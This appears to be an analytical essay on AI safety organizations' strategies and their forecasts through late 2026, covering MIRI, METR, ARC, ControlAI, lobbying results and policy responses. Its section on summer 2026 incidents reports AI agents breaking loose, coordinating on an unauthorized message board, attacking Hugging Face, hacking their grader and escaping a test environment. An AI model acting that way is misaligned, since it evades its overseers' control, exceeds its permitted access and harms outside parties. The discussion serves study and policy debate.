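When Bourgon announced the new strategy in 2024, one reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". The worry is reasonable because newcomers might believe the field's oldest institute when it says their work will come too late.

Funding shows little sign that MIRI's pessimism held back research organizations. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly nine times what MIRI expected to spend that year. Apollo and ARC were also hiring. These groups might have grown even faster if MIRI had been more hopeful, but nobody has measured that.

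Some advocates made the opposite complaint, that research had crowded out advocacy. The critic of responsible scaling policies guessed that plans built around them had absorbed about 60% of the safety community's talent and funding. Another participant thought that money spent on evaluations should have gone to public awareness and lobbying. Barnes replied that only two or three of METR's employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. An opponent then named 14 staff members who had long been part of the safety community. Their counts differed partly because Barnes counted technical researchers, while her opponent also included people who might have done other useful work, such as communications.

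Other readers doubted that MIRI's staff, many of them hired for their technical knowledge, had the skills for politics. One suggested that public outreach would need quite different people. Hobbhahn and Painter were invited to the 2026 Senate hearing for their technical expertise, which partly answers this objection. But they were there to explain evidence, which is close to their ordinary work, and did not have to build a coalition or win votes. Lisa Thiergart, the colleague who dissented from MIRI's decision, had wanted it to concentrate on technical arguments for officials, and METR and Apollo have since done much of that.

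One reader warned that if MIRI's staff stopped arguing with informed technical sceptics, those sceptics would eventually tell legislators why MIRI wasn't credible. Another answered that officials ask different questions from researchers, and that MIRI should spend its limited time on undecided officials.

### What a halt would be for

Another objection is that a halt helps only if someone makes progress on alignment while it lasts. One reader described the benefit as the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of useful research. If superintelligence is five years away and research continues at a steady rate, one extra year adds 20% to the total research done, the same as making researchers 20% faster.

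Christiano argued in his essay that people could do much of the necessary thinking in advance. He expects even a successful effort to produce a delay of only months or years, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. He also expects that period to be chaotic, with emergencies taking up most people's attention and AI systems still giving poor advice on unfamiliar problems. Researchers who started from nothing then might not get far.

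MIRI's leaders want a different kind of halt, one that could last for decades, long enough for people to become smarter and then take up alignment. A reader of the 2024 announcement said that researchers working on running human minds on computers need to be ready before a pause starts if it is likely to be short or fragile, but can build the whole field during the pause if it lasts indefinitely.

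Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long a halt would last. No government has yet agreed to a halt of any length, so Christiano's modest expectation is easier to believe. MIRI can still reasonably campaign for a halt while others prepare for it, but it then depends on groups like ARC to continue work that MIRI's leaders doubt will succeed.

### People who moved the other way

In March 2026, Leahy closed a research company to brief Congress. Later that year, Christiano made nearly the opposite move when running ARC's research became his main job. He kept some of his advisory work with governments and AI companies and said he might expand it again.

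MIRI also lost a senior communicator to research. The person who had built up its communications team and then helped Eliezer Yudkowsky through the writing and launch of his book began full-time technical alignment research on 1 January 2026. They moved mainly for personal reasons, having too little to do after the launch and feeling better suited to mathematical problems. They left MIRI on good terms, and told a surprised reader that a technical solution would still be necessary because MIRI didn't want to stop AI research forever.

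### Limits of the comparison

Four groups are a small sample, and they are not independent. METR came out of ARC, and its staff investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood's chief scientist. Apollo did not exist before ChatGPT, so it had no earlier strategy to keep or abandon. Only ARC and Redwood were in anything like MIRI's position in 2022. The comparison also includes only groups that survived, since a research group that lost hope and quietly closed would have left no strategy statements.

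Their founders may have held different beliefs from the start. Christiano's overall estimate of the risk of an AI takeover is roughly 20 to 30%, whereas the lowest estimate of the chance of catastrophe among five MIRI researchers surveyed in 2021 was 66%. People who disagree that much would probably choose different strategies after the same event, even if none of them had changed their minds about research. A person who wants to campaign is also unlikely to join ARC.

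## How the organizations' predictions had fared by late 2026

MIRI's leaders turned to governments because they expected alignment research to come too late. ControlAI's founders expected officials and voters to act once somebody told them plainly about the risk of extinction from AI. By December 2026, these forecasts could be compared with two or three years of events.

### How researchers judged alignment that autumn

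Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both were supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

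Some critics treat such warnings as advertising. The technology critic Paris Marx has called them a "science fictional storyline" meant to hype AI products, according to *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026). But a company gains little when its staff announce that they don't know how to control its future products, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

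Paul Christiano, who runs ARC and recently joined OpenAI's board, was hardly more hopeful in a November interview. Developers can fix the training flaws that reward cheating, and he expects this to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while rapidly improving AI.

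This view is a little less bleak than it sounds, because three independent approaches, each with a 40% chance of working, would give a 78% chance that at least one works. However, the approaches probably share weaknesses, and developers would also have to know which one had worked. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, sent a similar warning to the prime minister in a letter dated 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). Its directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A method could fall short of that demanding standard and still make disaster much less likely, but the directors also saw no reliable evidence that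 current techniques can keep more capable systems safe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that many years of slowdown would be necessary (Lifland, 2026). Lifland doubted that researchers were only a year or two from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up their work.

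None of these people thinks alignment research has succeeded, and MIRI's staff said much the same in 2024. The disagreement is over how much more time the research needs and whether anyone can get that time.

### The incidents of summer 2026

According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI's agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and soon reached the internet. The big waves of online activity came in June, and in July the agents attacked other companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the events had been much worse than that account suggested.

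The agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) described them attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

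Those agents were clearly pursuing goals their makers had not intended, so the incidents are good evidence that OpenAI's methods were unreliable, but weaker evidence that better methods would also fail. According to Amodei, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

There were also signs of improvement. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic said that their more powerful models seemed to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although a lapse by a powerful model can do more harm. The executives have an interest in saying so, but the claim could easily be true, since developers have strong commercial reasons to make models do what customers ask.

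Even so, a lower rate of misbehavior doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. Suppose an older model violates its limits once in 1,000 tasks and a newer one once in 10,000. If companies give the newer model 20 times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles, and each incident involves a more capable system.

### Why nobody can settle the first forecast yet

MIRI's forecast is about a system that can plan better than people, and no such system exists. Researchers can study a model that misbehaves today, correct it and try again. The five organizations all argue that people may not get a second try with superintelligence, so success with weaker models doesn't refute MIRI's forecast. Failures in weaker models don't confirm it either, because researchers may learn from them how to prevent worse ones.

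Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He called current models an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, MIRI's leaders gave up on research shortly before researchers had much better models to study. But his argument is a poor reply to FLI, which wanted the 2023 pause for writing safety rules as well as for research. He also runs Anthropic, which would have had to stop training larger models under the pause.

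It is also hard to say with much confidence whether researchers will finish in time, because the expected date of superintelligence keeps moving. A fall 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers implied human-level AI around 2032. Nikola Jurkovic, a writer on AI forecasting, once expected it in 2027. In February 2026, in an edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he moved his median to the end of 2029 because progress had been slower than he predicted. In November he moved it back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of a METR report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

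The campaigners could also change the outcome they predicted. If governments agreed to a halt, researchers might have decades instead of a few years, and nobody would find out whether a few years would have been enough. In the meantime, MIRI's case would weaken somewhat if the fixes that companies made after the summer's incidents still worked in much more capable models, though its leaders could still say that superintelligence is different.

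### ControlAI's 125 signatures

The prediction that officials would respond to plain warnings is easier to test, and ControlAI has the best records for testing it. Its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they began approaching British lawmakers in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI's staff agreed to sign.

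To find out whether that is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight other British ones. They chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns that differed in method, size and subject, and recorded how many people each had recruited, how quickly, with what staff, and what advantages it started with. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. ControlAI also supplied much of the data about itself, and its staff could comment on the draft. lgonza and the co-author disclosed the conflict of interest and asked for criticism.

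The table gives their figures for five campaigns, and the last column is simple division.

| Campaign and its cause | Lawmakers recruited | Time | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI (AI regulation) | 125 MPs, peers and members of devolved legislatures | 16 months | 94 |
| Zero Hour (a climate bill) | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 |
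| Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 17 |

The paper concluded that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. ControlAI's record is good, but this conclusion depends on how signatories are counted. Only 93 of the 125 sit at Westminster, about half of them in the House of Commons. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited roughly 35 a year, about the same rate as Zero Hour and well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. Zero Hour also had only one or two people working on Parliament, while ControlAI had about three.

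The campaigns also asked for different things. The paper gives ControlAI credit for raising a new subject, since the climate campaigners started with a cause that Parliament already accepted. That is fair, although novelty can also help, because parties have not yet told their members what position to take. The paper also rates ControlAI's request as high-commitment, which seems generous for a statement asking the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

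The signatures matter only if they lead to laws. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It is much closer to what ControlAI wants than the statement is, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The House had not considered it by the time of the comparison.

ControlAI had also been talking to backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills reach Parliament, so a campaign could persuade many backbenchers and still get no law. Official records show that between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1.

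Emails from the public were less productive. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. This seems to support ControlAI's emphasis on briefing lawmakers in person.

### The warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and by September there were more than 1,300.

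Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote in a post that the companies were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post received more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about a million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

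Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

Lichtenberg thinks the public was ready to listen because it had turned against data centers. By then 64% of Americans said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also suggests a cascade, in which people believe a claim partly because they keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. But a majority already opposed data centers in February and March, about when Sharma's warning drew little attention. The hacking incidents came between that warning and Coxon's, so they may explain more of the difference in attention.

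The response also fits Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour's 2023 complaint that experts' silence was one of the biggest obstacles to a stop. Once insiders spoke plainly, powerful people paid attention, but not everyone did. When wennerberg asked at Marx's book talk why data center protesters and extinction campaigners had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.

### What companies and governments did

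Amodei called for a slowdown the same month. He said that AI had been drastically accelerating AI research since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He committed Anthropic to giving employee-like access to outside evaluators such as METR.

In November he went further and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that attributes the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment and denies that any incident caused it. Amodei still considered a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

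The delay was more than talk, because a company that delays its own training gives up some of its lead. But only one company is delaying, and it does so voluntarily and can stop at any time. OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August, while it was still investigating the summer's incidents.

President Donald Trump's administration also relied on voluntary action. On 29 September the White House announced an accord, signed by six AI companies, on what it called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its measures as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

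British politicians used stronger language. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said he would form and chair a Cabinet committee on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20. Countries would commit to keeping AI under human control, requiring openness about risks, letting independent experts check developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. None of these commitments explicitly prohibits superintelligence, though a strict reading of the first might rule it out.

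By early December 2026, no government had imposed a halt or a pause. Officials had acted, as ControlAI's founders predicted, but with measures far milder than a ban.

### How much the advocates caused

In their own explanations, officials mostly point to the incidents. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI about the attack on Hugging Face and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that recent incidents had damaged trust in AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law.

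Burnham credited his talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. Amodei mentioned the 2023 idea of a pause only to reject it.

Politicians rarely credit lobbyists, so their silence about ControlAI is weak evidence that it had no influence. ControlAI's staff had briefed the prime minister's office by May, and lawmakers who already knew the argument may have understood the summer's news more quickly. Britain is the most likely place to find such an effect. Researchers could compare what briefed and unbriefed MPs did after the attack on Hugging Face, but they would need to allow for the possibility that MPs who accept a briefing may already be more interested in AI.

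Officials chose incident reports, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, all of which METR and similar research groups had been asking for. Advocates may have made officials more worried, but researchers supplied more of the ideas that officials and companies adopted. The incidents probably mattered most, since the July letter, Onwurah's questions and Amodei's change of mind all followed them.

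Some advocates have also had trouble putting the argument plainly. In November MIRI launched a public campaign with a video, which it planned to show in cinemas, and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a reader objected that the video doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone, so the emotional appeal only persuades people that extinction is bad. Others answered that many people respond better when the emotional appeal comes before the argument. MIRI's communications manager had argued in 2024 that only the full message could persuade anyone to support a halt, and by that standard the video may fail to win that support.

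### Whether there is time for campaigns

In November 2026, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argued that the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody slowed development. Jurkovic thought that in a substantial share of futures, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He also thought most people in non-technical safety work were pursuing plans that were unlikely to pay off by then.

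He recommended three alternatives. Campaigners could press the AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments. They could lobby for a statute or an executive order in California, where CAIS had come close to winning a law in 2024. If an incident about ten times worse than the Hugging Face attack occurred within six months, they could lobby Congress or the president to respond with a pause. He thought technical researchers outside the companies should mostly measure AI progress and collect evidence of danger, while some people continued to work on alignment in case superintelligence did arrive soon.

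If Jurkovic is right, much of ControlAI's work in Britain will come too late, since signatures from British backbenchers are unlikely to stop an American company within a year. FLI's efforts to build a broad alliance of churches and unions would have the same problem. But his advice depends on a date that he had already moved twice that year. If progress slows again, people who abandoned long projects for a one-year push may regret it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought superintelligence in 2027 was possible but not the most likely outcome. He criticized both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the crucial events happen later.

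Pressing the companies directly is also difficult, because even Amodei, one of the executives most willing to slow down, thinks a pause is undesirable. But he went from considering a slowdown pointless to delaying his own company's training, so companies may be easier to influence than governments in the short run.

### Results and reasons

These events can show whether a forecast was accurate, but they are weak evidence of why an organization acted on it. MIRI announced its turn to advocacy in January 2024, so its leaders can't have been reacting to rogue agents in 2026. If researchers solved alignment next year, MIRI's leaders would have been wrong to doubt the research, but that doubt would still be why they chose advocacy. A halt would show that campaigning could work, but not whether they took it up because their own research had failed or because the public had started to listen.

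Results are also a poor guide to whether a long shot was sensible. ControlAI's staff gave their $50 million plan a 10% chance of securing a ban. Suppose a critic puts the chance at 1.6%, and a donor starts out thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right. If the campaign fails, the probability that the staff were right falls only from 50% to about 48%, because both estimates made failure very likely. Success would raise it to about 86%. By that calculation, donors could learn almost nothing about ControlAI's judgment from the absence of a ban, even after the campaign had spent all the money.
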